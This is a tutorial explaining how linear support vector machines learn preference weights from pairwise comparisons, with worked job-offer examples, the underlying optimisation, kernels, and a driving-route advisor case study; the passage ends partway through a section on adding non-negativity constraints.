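# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons with linear support vector machines

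## Preferences, features and weighted sums

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with estimating what people want from their choices. Given records of the form "this person preferred this option to that one", a program looks for a rule that fits those choices and predicts new ones. One of the simplest rules is to multiply each property of an option by a weight, add up the results and pick the option with the higher total. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting items into two classes, can learn these weights from the records.

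### Job offers as numbers

Suppose a job seeker cares about two things, the yearly salary and the number of days a week she may work at home. If we write the salary in units of 10,000, an offer of 60,000 with one day at home becomes (6, 1), and an offer of 50,000 with four days at home becomes (5, 4). The numbers are *features*, and the list of them is the offer's *feature vector*. A method that uses only this vector cannot take into account anything left out of it, such as the commute or the future colleagues.

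When a person says she would take one offer over another, that recorded judgement is a *comparison*. A *utility function* u gives each option a number so that she prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) (Benavoli, 2024, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*). For a finite set of options, such a function exists when her preferences meet two conditions. She must not prefer x to y and also y to x, and if x is no better than z, and z is no better than y, then x must be no better than y. People sometimes break these conditions. When they do, no utility function fits every comparison, and a learner can only find one that fits most of them.

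A *linear utility* is a weighted sum of the features, U(x) = w·x, which for the job offers means

U = w₁ × salary + w₂ × days at home.

The list w = (w₁, w₂) is the *weight vector*. With weights (2, 1) the first offer scores 2×6 + 1×1 = 13 and the second 2×5 + 1×4 = 14, which agrees with her choice. The ratio of two weights is a *trade-off rate*. Here the ratio is 2, so one unit of salary makes up for two days at home, and a day at home is worth 5,000 a year to her.

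A single weight doesn't measure importance, because it depends on the units of its feature. If salaries are written in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the salary weight drops from 2 to 0.2, although the woman's preferences are the same. The trade-off rate, stated with its units, doesn't change, so a day at home is still worth 5,000 in salary.

A linear utility also gives every extra unit of a feature the same value. The fifth day at home counts for as much as the first, and an extra 10,000 counts for as much on top of a large salary as on top of a small one. Many people do not reason this way. Someone choosing between jobs may refuse any salary below a certain minimum, however many days at home the job offers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should receive a donated kidney and found that 10 of them applied thresholds or other non-linear rules to the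 patients' features (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025).

### What choices reveal about the weights

Each comparison narrows the range of possible trade-off rates. Her choice of (5, 4) over (6, 1) means that 5w₁ + 4w₂ > 6w₁ + w₂, or w₁ < 3w₂, so a unit of salary is worth less to her than three days at home. If she also prefers (6, 2) to (5, 3), then w₁ > w₂, and a unit of salary is worth more than one day. Together, the two choices put the rate between one and three days per unit of salary.

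We cannot determine the scale of the weights from the choices. The vectors (2, 1), (4, 2) and (200, 100) all predict the same decisions, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number and keeps the offers in the same order. The totals 13 and 14 therefore rank the two offers but do not measure amounts of satisfaction.

Finding the weights is a task for a *linear classifier*, which puts each item into one of two classes by computing a weighted sum and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the woman looks at offers one at a time and marks each as worth an interview or not, and that she says yes whenever 2 × salary + days is more than 13. On a chart with salary on one axis and days on the other, the offers that score exactly 13, such as (6, 1) and (5, 3), form a straight line. The offer (5, 4) falls on the "yes" side and (5, 2) on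 the "no" side. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. The boundary is usually called the *separating plane*, whatever the number of features.

The weight vector is perpendicular to the separating plane and points to the "yes" side, so finding the plane gives the weights up to their overall scale. Many planes may separate the same examples, and an SVM uses the one farthest from the nearest examples. A comparison involves two offers, but subtracting one offer's feature vector from the other's turns the comparison into a single example for the classifier.

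### Why researchers ask for comparisons

The woman could express her preferences more directly by rating each offer out of ten, or by stating how much salary and working at home each matter to her.

People use rating scales differently. Two applicants may rank three offers in the same order, while one rates them 9, 8 and 7 and the other rates them 6, 3 and 1. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), a paper on miscalibrated reviewers, quotes Freund and colleagues' remark that viewers "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences". Averaging such ratings mixes differences between the raters with differences between the options. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem of scale because people only say which of two options they prefer.

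Ratings might contain all the information that comparisons do, since sorting rated items shows which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

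| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
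| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People who compared items made fewer errors on every task and finished sooner than people who scored them. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one. A follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), adds the statistical argument that sorting scores would be as good as asking for comparisons only if both kinds of answer had the same kind of noise, which they do not.

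The table is weaker support in the case of preferences than it looks, because only the last two rows concern matters of opinion, and the gaps there are 5 and 2 percentage points. Those rows have no correct answer to check against, so "error" means disagreement between people, some of which may be a difference of taste. Each comparison also gives only a yes-or-no answer, while a score can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons give the better final estimate only when their noise is low enough to make up for this.

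In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. Fifteen experts took part, five for each of three types of painting, and they judged five aspects such as composition and brush technique. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, a difference that could by itself make the rankings from comparisons steadier, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they equalised the number of judgements. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, also found higher agreement between raters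 who compared than between raters who used a scale.

People could instead be asked for the weights themselves, but they may not know them. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked participants to choose 14 times among three hypothetical high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer compared these stated weights with weights estimated from the actual choices. Across four studies, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different choice in 16 to 21 per cent of decisions.

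Fourteen choices are few, so part of the mismatch must come from noise in the estimates. To measure how much, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly. In the first study, the correlation was 0.79 for the simulated people and 0.52 for the real ones, so noise explains some of the mismatch but leaves much of it unexplained.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more accurate self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine attributes, and then reported the weights they thought they had used. The correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Leaving out the many participants who had relied on a single attribute lowered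 these figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

The two sets of correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, so a participant does well if she knows which attributes mattered most to her. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated across people, which tests whether those who claim to care more about graduation rates than others do actually put more weight on them. It seems quite possible for the same person to pass the first test and fail the second. Morris and colleagues also fitted several decision rules and found that only 40 per cent of participants used a full weighted sum, while the rest took shortcuts. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier research underrated self-knowledge because it assumed that everyone weighed every attribute.

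Another obstacle arises when the features are measurements that the person never thinks about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people who first stated how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. They built a measurable stand-in for each quality, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". A person's stated priorities barely predicted the weights of the stand-ins in their ratings. The ratings were most strongly associated with the length of the answer, which the survey had not asked about.

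Poor self-knowledge only partly explains this. People who said that a quality mattered to them did give relatively higher ratings to the models that other participants saw as strong on that quality, and people who had asked for shorter answers did put less weight on length. Most of the stand-ins for these qualities matched readers' perceptions poorly. But a linear utility needs weights for measured features, and a person who can say "I want factual answers" can't readily give a weight for capitalised words, though one can be estimated from her choices.

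### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which option a person preferred, but not how strongly. The woman may slightly prefer (5, 4) to (6, 1) and strongly prefer (9, 4) to (3, 0), yet each preference goes into the data as one comparison. The weights (2, 1) imply utility gaps of 1 and 16 between these offers, but the ratio of the gaps depends on the assumption that her utility is a weighted sum. A non-linear utility could order every offer in the same way and give a different ratio.

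In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), one language model corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, and another words its answers slightly better on two others. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although most people would give up both improvements in wording for the medical correction. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no procedure that uses only the wins and losses on each question can always pick the model that its developer would prefer overall.

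Their remedy is to ask how much money an improvement would be worth. They collected such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and the annotators reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, since only the first model had been trained on the kind of answer it had to predict. The amounts were also hypothetical, as nobody actually paid. Zhao and colleagues had a related problem with the paintings. Comparisons gave them a ranking in arbitrary units, and they had to return to the ratings on which the experts agreed most closely to place it on the 1-to-5 scale.

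### From ordinal regression to reward models

Between 1998 and 2000, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin developed a way to train SVMs on comparisons. *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, by Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, shows that predicting grades that have an order but no measured distance between them, such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant" for a document, reduces to classifying pairs of objects. In 2000 Fiechter and Rogers applied the approach to advice on driving routes, and in 2002 Thorsten Joachims published a version for web search that drew its comparisons from users' clicks. Developers of language models now use people's choices between pairs of answers to fit *reward models*, functions that score a system's answers to guide its training. The usual procedure, described by Whitfill and Slocum, replaces the SVM's penalty with a logistic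 one (the Bradley–Terry model), and the reward model is typically a large neural network instead of a weighted sum of named features.

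## How a linear SVM turns comparisons into weights

### From comparisons to difference vectors

A weight vector w agrees with a person's choice of offer A over offer B when A has the higher total, that is, when w·A > w·B. Subtracting w·B from both sides gives w·A − w·B > 0, which is the same as

w·(A − B) > 0.

The *difference vector* of a comparison, written d, is A − B. For the woman who chose (5, 4) over (6, 1), d = (−1, 3), because the job she took pays 10,000 less and allows three more days at home. Applying her weights (2, 1) to d gives 2×(−1) + 1×3 = 1, which is the gap between her totals of 14 and 13.

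The condition w·d > 0 places d on the positive side of a plane perpendicular to w. If we write the rejected offer first, the difference becomes −d and must lie on the negative side. Each comparison therefore gives a two-class classifier one positive example, d, and one negative example, −d. Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Analogy-Based Preference Learning with Kernels*, point out that in principle any method for two-class problems can then find the weights. The negative example adds no information, because w·(−d) < 0 whenever w·d > 0, so it is enough to write every comparison with the preferred offer first.

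A classifier of single offers needs a threshold, such as the total of 13 above which the woman wanted an interview. For difference vectors the threshold has to be zero, so the separating plane passes through the origin. Two identical offers have d = 0, and neither is preferable. With any other threshold, d and −d would fall on the same side of the plane whenever the two offers were similar enough, and swapping them would not reverse the prediction.

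Subtraction removes everything that the two options share. If both jobs are in the same city, the city contributes nothing to d. The job seeker's age also cancels, because it is the same whichever offer she considers. To let the weights vary with age, an analyst must multiply age by the features of the offers and add the products as new features. If a feature never differs within a comparison, its entry in every difference vector is zero, so the choices contain no information about its weight. An SVM gives such a feature a weight of exactly zero, which is easy to misread as a sign that people do not care about it.

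Taking the difference also removes the level of each feature. The offers (7, 1) and (4, 2) have the same difference, (3, −1), as the offers (13, 1) and (10, 2), so anyone with a linear utility must choose the same way in both pairs. Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier study a looser form of this inference, in which a preference for A over B is evidence for C over D to the degree that A relates to B as C relates to D. Under a linear utility, the inference is certain whenever the two differences are equal.

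### Ranking errors and classification errors

Herbrich and colleagues use a theorem to justify converting grades into pairs. They take a set of documents that a reader has graded by relevance and form every pair whose grades differ. For example, one relevant, one partially relevant and two irrelevant documents make six pairs. The two irrelevant documents have the same grade, so five comparisons remain.

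Their theorem covers any rule that assigns grades to objects, whether or not it uses a weighted sum. On the training data, the rate at which a rule puts pairs in the wrong order is a constant multiple of its error rate as a classifier of pairs. The constant depends on the numbers of objects and pairs and is the same for every rule, so the rule that makes the fewest classification errors also makes the fewest ranking errors. Giving the same grade to two objects that the reader graded differently counts as an error.

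A classifier of pairs could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Herbrich and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier of pairs may do this. A utility function rules out such cycles. If the utility is linear, w·(A − B) and w·(B − C) add up to w·(A − C), so when the first two are positive, the third is too, and A ranks above C.

The utility function can also predict grades. For each pair of neighbouring grades, Herbrich and colleagues find the two training objects, one from each grade, whose utilities are closest, and put the boundary halfway between those utilities.

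They also give a bound on the error for new pairs, which is the theoretical argument for a large margin. If a utility function orders every training pair correctly and the smallest utility gap within a pair is γ, then with high probability its chance of misordering a new pair is below a limit that falls as the number of training pairs grows. The limit rises with the flexibility of the set of functions the program chose from, measured by the largest number of objects those functions can put in every possible order with gaps of a given size. That number falls as the required gap grows, so a larger γ gives a better guarantee. Doubling the weights doubles every gap, so values of γ are only comparable between weight vectors of the same length.

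The formula for this limit divides by the number of pairs, which makes it too optimistic when pairs share objects. Ten relevant and ten irrelevant documents make 100 pairs, but each document appears in ten of them, so one badly described document can spoil all ten. Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, derive a bound that accounts for this overlap. It has the same form as the bound for ordinary classifiers, but how fast it improves depends on the size of the smaller group of documents (here 10), not the number of pairs (100). The problem does not arise in a survey that draws two new offers for every question.

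### Margin, slack and the penalty C

The distance from a difference vector d to the separating plane is w·d / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *margin* is the smallest of these distances, and an SVM makes it as large as possible. Because choices do not determine the scale of w, we can fix that scale by requiring w·d ≥ 1 for every comparison, with equality for the difference vector nearest the plane. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so maximizing it means finding the shortest w that meets these requirements.

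People make mistakes, so the requirements have to be flexible. Each comparison receives a *slack* ξ, the amount by which it misses the required value of 1, and every unit of slack costs C. The full problem is to

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison i.

A comparison with a slack between 0 and 1 is in the right order, but the two totals are closer than the margin requires. A slack of exactly 1 means the totals are equal, and a slack above 1 means the rejected option scores higher. For given weights, the smallest permitted slack is max(0, 1 − w·d), the *hinge loss*. A large C makes the program fit the recorded choices as closely as it can, while a small C leads to shorter weight vectors and more slack. Analysts commonly hold back some comparisons and choose the C whose weights predict them best.

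Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, gives the problem in this form under the name *ranking SVM*. He pictures each option as a point projected perpendicularly onto a line in the direction of w. The order of the projections along the line is the predicted ranking, and the margin is the distance between the closest two projections that the ranking must keep apart.

The total slack is a workable substitute for the number of comparisons that the weights get wrong. Joachims notes that minimising the number of errors directly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. Every misordered comparison has a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is never smaller than the number of errors. Minimising the total slack is also a convex problem, so a program that improves the weights step by step cannot get stuck at a solution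 that is only locally the best.

To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier α ≥ 0 to each requirement w·d ≥ 1 − ξ. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Σ αᵢdᵢ,

so the learned weight vector is a sum of difference vectors, each multiplied by its α. This is why a feature that never differs within a comparison gets a weight of zero. The derivative with respect to the slack adds the condition that no α exceeds C. Substituting both results leaves the *dual problem*, which has the α values as its only unknowns:

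maximise Σ αᵢ − ½‖Σ αᵢdᵢ‖² subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

A comparison that exceeds the required value of 1 has α = 0, and removing it would not change the weights. A comparison with positive slack has α = C, the most influence a single judgement can have. A comparison that meets the requirement exactly can have any α from 0 to C. The difference vectors with a positive α are the *support vectors*.

The dual that Herbrich and colleagues print has an extra condition, Σ αᵢzᵢ = 0, where z is +1 if the preferred option comes first in the pair and −1 if it comes second. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, explain that this condition comes from the intercept, or offset, of an ordinary classifier. A utility function has no intercept, and the condition does harm in the ranking problem. If every pair starts with the preferred option, every z is +1, so the non-negative α values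 must add up to zero. Every α is then zero, and so are the weights. A classifier with an intercept could fit all such data by always predicting that the first option wins. When the pairs are in mixed order, the condition permits nonzero weights, but these can depend on which option is written first in each pair. Herbrich and colleagues have no intercept in their original problem, so the condition seems to be a leftover from the standard SVM.

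### Three choices between jobs

Suppose a second job seeker, a man who values days at home more than the woman did, makes three choices. Salaries are again in units of 10,000.

| He prefers | to | Difference vector d | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, −1) | a home day is worth less than 30,000 |
| (4, 3) | (5, 2) | (−1, 1) | a home day is worth more than 10,000 |
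| (6, 3) | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | nothing about the trade-off, as (6, 3) is better on both features |

Any trade-off rate between 10,000 and 30,000 per home day fits all three choices. The SVM requires each difference vector to score at least 1, so (3, −1) and (−1, 1) give the constraints 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the second constraint then gives w₂ ≥ 2. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both is w = (1, 2), which values a home day at 20,000. The remaining difference vector, (2, 1), scores 4, well above the required 1.

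The corresponding multipliers are α = (1.5, 3.5, 0), since 1.5×(3, −1) + 3.5×(−1, 1) = (1, 2). The result holds for any C of at least 3.5, the largest multiplier. As a check, the dual objective is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which equals ½‖w‖² in the original problem. The margin is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

A program can find these multipliers by starting them all at zero and repeatedly setting one α at a time to its best value between 0 and C, given the others. The first pass through the man's three choices produces (0.1, 0.7, 0.24), and further passes approach (1.5, 3.5, 0). Steinwart and colleagues point out that changing one α at a time is possible only without the intercept condition, which forces a program to change at least two at once. But changing one at a time was too slow in their experiments, and they developed a method that chooses two at a time.

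With a smaller C, the program no longer pays the full price of fitting the choice of (4, 3) over (5, 2).

| C | Weights | Value of a home day | Slack on (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 5,000 | 1.2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.7, 1.1) | about 15,700 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 or more | (1, 2) | 20,000 | 0 |

At C = 1 the two offers tie, and at C = 0.5 the weights rank them in the wrong order, even though other weights would fit all his comparisons. An error on the training data therefore does not prove that the man contradicted himself or that his utility is non-linear.

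The figure of 20,000 also needs some caution, because his choices only establish a range from 10,000 to 30,000, and the margin rule picks the point within it. Suppose he had chosen (3, 4), rather than (4, 3), over (5, 2). The new difference vector, (−2, 2), leaves the range unchanged. But it is twice as long as (−1, 1) and lies twice as far from any given plane, so the plane can tilt towards it. The SVM now returns (0.75, 1.25), or about 16,700 per day. Changing the units of a feature can move the estimate for the same reason.

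### When a person gives opposite answers

Later, the man compares (4, 3) and (5, 2) again, and this time he prefers (5, 2). The data now contain both (−1, 1) and its opposite, (1, −1). As long as the utility gap between the two offers is no larger than 1, moving the weights towards either answer reduces its slack and increases the other's by the same amount, so their combined slack is always 2. Both answers get the multiplier C, so they cancel in the sum w = Σαd.

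The two remaining choices give w = (0.4, 0.2), and the estimated value of a home day falls from 20,000 to 5,000. Increasing C does not help, because the result is the same for every C of at least 0.2.

This estimate has hardly any basis in what he said. The choice of (7, 1) over (4, 2) still shows that a home day is worth less than 30,000, but nothing now sets a lower limit. The weights (0.4, 0.2) are the difference vector (2, 1) divided by 5. That vector comes from the choice of (6, 3) over (4, 2), which any job seeker who likes both money and days at home would make. If he had instead chosen (7, 3) over (4, 2), which is just as obvious, the SVM would have returned (1/3, 0), giving a home day a value of zero. Before reading a trade-off rate from a weight vector, an analyst should check that the data contain choices that set both an upper and a lower limit on that rate.

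If the man answers the question a third time and again prefers (4, 3), the weights go back to (1, 2) for any C of at least 3.5. A single uncontradicted answer produces the same weights, so the estimate doesn't show that he once answered differently.

He might also say that he likes the two offers equally. Entering this as one comparison in each direction would again have no effect unless the weights put the two offers more than 1 apart, and the usual ranking SVM leaves such answers out. *Support vector comparison machines* (Venuto, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) trains on them by treating a utility gap of up to 1 as no difference. Its method looks for weights that keep options judged equal within that gap and push the others further apart. It predicted better than the ranking SVM on simulated data and on sushi preferences when the data contained ties.

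### When no weights fit

Opposite answers to the same question are the simplest case in which no weight vector agrees with every comparison. In general, no weight vector agrees with every comparison if and only if we can multiply the difference vectors by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that the results add up to the zero vector.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose Σλᵢdᵢ = 0 for some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, at least one of them positive. Then Σλᵢ(w·dᵢ) = 0 for any w. If w fitted every comparison, each w·dᵢ would be positive and so would the sum, so no w can fit them all.

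For the other direction, suppose no such combination exists. With two features, the weighted averages of the difference vectors fill a polygon, which by assumption does not contain the origin. Let p be the polygon's nearest point to the origin. For every difference vector d, p·d is at least ‖p‖², because otherwise a small step from p towards d would stay inside the polygon and come closer to the origin. Since ‖p‖² is positive, p is a weight vector that fits every comparison.

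The SVM with a sufficiently large C returns this vector at a different scale. In the original job example, the nearest point is 0.3×(3, −1) + 0.7×(−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), which is the weight vector (1, 2) divided by 5. The distance from the origin to this point is the margin, about 0.45. When the comparisons conflict, the polygon contains the origin and no positive margin exists.

Software can run the test with linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear requirements has a solution. Venuto and colleagues use the same kind of test for data that include ties.

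A cycle of preferences always fails the test, because its difference vectors add up to zero. Sensible preferences can also fail it. Suppose a shopper who owns no shoes can have one left and one right shoe (1, 1), two left shoes (2, 0), or two right shoes (0, 2). She prefers (1, 1) to each of the others, so the difference vectors are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which also add up to zero.

The matched pair lies exactly halfway between two left shoes and two right shoes. A weighted sum gives a midpoint the average of the endpoints' scores, so it can never rank the midpoint above both. An SVM trained on the shopper's choices returns the weights (0, 0), which would describe someone indifferent to shoes.

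The man produced the same two difference vectors when he reversed his answer about (4, 3) and (5, 2). Only he contradicted himself, but after the subtraction his data and hers are identical. An analyst can tell the two cases apart only by checking whether the original options were the same in both comparisons.

### Added features and kernels

A weighted sum can fit the shopper's choices if the third feature is the number of left shoes multiplied by the number of right shoes. The options are then (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the difference vectors are (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). The SVM returns w = (0, 0, 1), which fits both choices. The method has not changed, and the utility is still linear in the three features, but it is no longer linear in the numbers of left and right shoes.

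The product fits these two comparisons but is a poor measure of how useful the shoes are. One left shoe and five right shoes score 1×5 = 5, while two complete pairs score only 2×2 = 4. A person has to think of a better feature, such as the number of complete pairs.

A *kernel* adds many such features at once. It is a function K(x, x′) that multiplies two enlarged feature vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, without writing the enlarged vectors out. For example, with two features, the quadratic kernel K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)² implicitly uses both features, their squares, their product and a constant, which cancels in every comparison. For (1, 1) and (2, 0), x·x′ = 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, so the kernel gives (2 + 1)² = 9.

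The dual problem makes this possible because it uses the difference vectors only through their products with one another. Herbrich and colleagues expand each such product into four products of single options and replace each of the four with a kernel value. If Aᵢ is the preferred and Bᵢ the rejected option in comparison i, the learned utility is

U(x) = Σ αᵢ [K(Aᵢ, x) − K(Bᵢ, x)].

For the shopper, the quadratic kernel gives α = 1/8 for both comparisons, and the formula simplifies to U = −(left − right)²/4. The matched pair scores 0 and the two unmatched options score −1, which is consistent with her choices. But this utility only penalises mismatches, so ten complete pairs and no shoes at all also score 0. The product feature fits the same two choices and ranks two pairs above one. We cannot tell from her choices which utility is right, because she has never compared one pair with two.

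Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier define a kernel that compares pairs of options instead of single options. For features scaled from 0 to 1, it gives two pairs a high similarity when the feature differences within each pair have the same sign and nearly the same size. A non-linear classifier that uses this kernel can produce preference cycles, because its output need not be a difference between two utilities. The analogy-based ranking method they build on ends by combining the results for all pairs into one consensus ranking.

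Herbrich and colleagues tested a kernel method, not a plain weighted sum, in their two experiments. In one, they drew 1,000 random points in a unit square and gave each the utility 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), which is high when both features are high or both are low. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ has this shape, but the quadratic kernel can represent it. They added random noise, divided the utilities into five grades, and trained on samples of 5 to 45 points, repeating each sample size 100 times.

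Their method needed fewer points than a multi-class SVM, which treats the five grades as unrelated categories and draws a separate boundary for each pair of grades. Their method also performed about as well as support vector regression, which predicts the grade as a number. They attribute the similar results to the spacing of the grades, which suited the error tolerance they had set for the regression. The experiment therefore shows that using the order of the grades helps, but not that pairs are the only good way to use it.

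The other experiment used real documents from OHSUMED, a collection of 348,566 documents with 106 search queries. Herbrich and colleagues used one query, about the side effects of combining progesterone with oestrogen replacement therapy, for which 107 documents had relevance grades. They described each document by the words it contained, trained on 6 to 24 documents and predicted the order of the rest. Their method again made fewer errors than the multi-class SVM, though a single query is a small test. Both methods used the quadratic kernel, so the result doesn't show whether a plain weighted sum of the word features would have done as well. Herbrich and colleagues also set C to 1,000,000 in both experiments, which leaves almost no tolerance for inconsistent grades.

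A kernel makes the result harder to interpret. With 20 features, the quadratic kernel implicitly uses 230, made up of the 20 original features, their squares and 190 products. The Gaussian kernel, another common choice, implicitly uses infinitely many features, and the utility can be written only as a sum over the training comparisons.

Even a single product removes the fixed trade-off rate. If a job seeker's utility is w₁ × salary + w₂ × days + w₃ × salary × days, one more day at home is worth about

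(w₂ + w₃ × salary) / (w₁ + w₃ × days)

units of salary. With the weights (1, 2, 0.5), a home day is worth 20,000 to someone who earns 40,000 and has two days at home, and 30,000 to someone who earns 80,000 and has the same two days. This may well be closer to how people feel about their jobs, but the value of a day now has to be worked out separately for each offer.

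## Learning a driver's route preferences

Two people driving between the same places may want different routes if one dislikes turns and the other only wants to arrive early. Navigation systems of the late 1990s usually offered the fastest or the shortest route, and a driver who disliked it could do little about it. Researchers at DaimlerChrysler in Palo Alto built a program that learned each driver's trade-offs from the routes she picked. In *Learning Subjective Functions with Large Margins*, Fiechter and Rogers (2000) trained it with a variant of the linear SVM.

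### The Adaptive Route Advisor

Rogers, Fiechter and Langley, in *A Route Advice Agent that Models Driver Preferences*, describe the program, which they called the Adaptive Route Advisor. It treats a map as a network of intersections joined by stretches of road. Each stretch has a length and a driving time, and the program also counts turns and intersections. The cost of a route is the weighted sum

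c = w₁ × time + w₂ × distance + w₃ × turns + w₄ × intersections.

Drivers usually want less of all four, so the preferred route should have the lower cost. The cost c is a linear utility with its sign reversed (U = −c). The ratio of two weights is again a trade-off rate, such as 30 seconds per turn.

The program first shows the driver two routes, one that is best under the current weights and one from a different set of weights, to learn more about her preferences. She can then ask for a route that is faster or shorter, or that has fewer turns, fewer intersections or less time on highways. The program raises the weight of that feature and lowers the others until the best route changes noticeably. When she selects one of N routes, the program records N − 1 comparisons, one between the selected route and each of the others. Picking one of four routes therefore gives three comparisons, but no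 information about how she would rank the three she rejected.

The route planner uses the learned weights to calculate a route's cost, which is the sum of the costs of its parts. It can therefore use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost path through a network. The algorithm always extends the lowest-cost partial route found so far, which works only if adding more road never lowers the cost. A rule such as "at most five turns" would need a different search, because the cost of the next turn depends on how many turns came before.

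The weighted sum also limits which routes the planner can suggest. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes with 10 turns, another takes 20 minutes with 2 turns, and a third takes 16 minutes with 7 turns. Neither of the first two beats the third on both features, but their average, 15 minutes and 6 turns, does. With positive weights, the third route's weighted sum is therefore higher than the average of the other two sums, and so higher than at least one of them. The planner will never choose the third route, even for a driver who would like it best.

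### Drivers who seemed to like longer routes

The first version of the program learned its weights with a *perceptron*, an older method that changes the weights only when they get a comparison wrong. If the preferred route has features x and the rejected route has features y, the perceptron adds a small multiple of y − x to the weights.

For example, suppose the weights are 1 per minute and 0.5 per turn, and a driver prefers a route of 20 minutes with 3 turns to one of 17 minutes with 8 turns. The costs are 21.5 and 21, so the preferred route wrongly has the higher cost. Adding 0.1 × (−3, 5) changes the weights to (0.7, 1), and the costs become 17 and 19.9. The perceptron repeats this for all comparisons until it makes no more mistakes or reaches a fixed number of passes. Its updates don't favor a large margin, and if the comparisons conflict, the weights never converge.

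When Rogers and his colleagues applied the perceptron to real people's choices, many of the trade-off rates were negative. One participant's rate between turns and distance was −1,027 feet. Rogers and his colleagues interpret this to mean that a route with one more turn would have a lower cost if it was also more than 1,027 feet longer. Taken literally, this person disliked turns but enjoyed extra distance. Such weights also caused a practical problem, because they could give a stretch of road a negative cost. In an earlier report, *Personalized Driving Route Recommendations* (1998), Rogers and Langley note that negative costs sent the planner into an infinite loop.

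The likely cause was the set of routes offered. For each trip, the participants compared the fastest route, the shortest route, the one with the fewest turns and the one with the fewest intersections. Each route was the best on some feature, so people hardly ever compared a route with one that was worse in every respect. If the faster of two routes is always longer, someone who always picks the faster one makes the same choices as someone who likes routes that are both fast and long. Choosing a route that is better in every respect helps to show that the driver wants less of each feature, although it doesn't show how much of one feature the driver would trade for another.

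### Adding common sense to the SVM

Rogers and colleagues planned to eliminate the negative trade-off rates with background knowledge, such as the fact that drivers prefer a shorter route when all else is equal. Fiechter and Rogers count it as an advantage of their SVM method that such knowledge can easily be added as constraints. The simplest constraint is that no weight may be negative. With that constraint, an SVM can also minimise the sum of the weights in place of the squared length of the weight vector. If d is the preferred route's features minus the rejected route's, the problem with slack is then to

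minimise Σ wⱼ + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·dᵢ ≤ −1 + ξᵢ, wⱼ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

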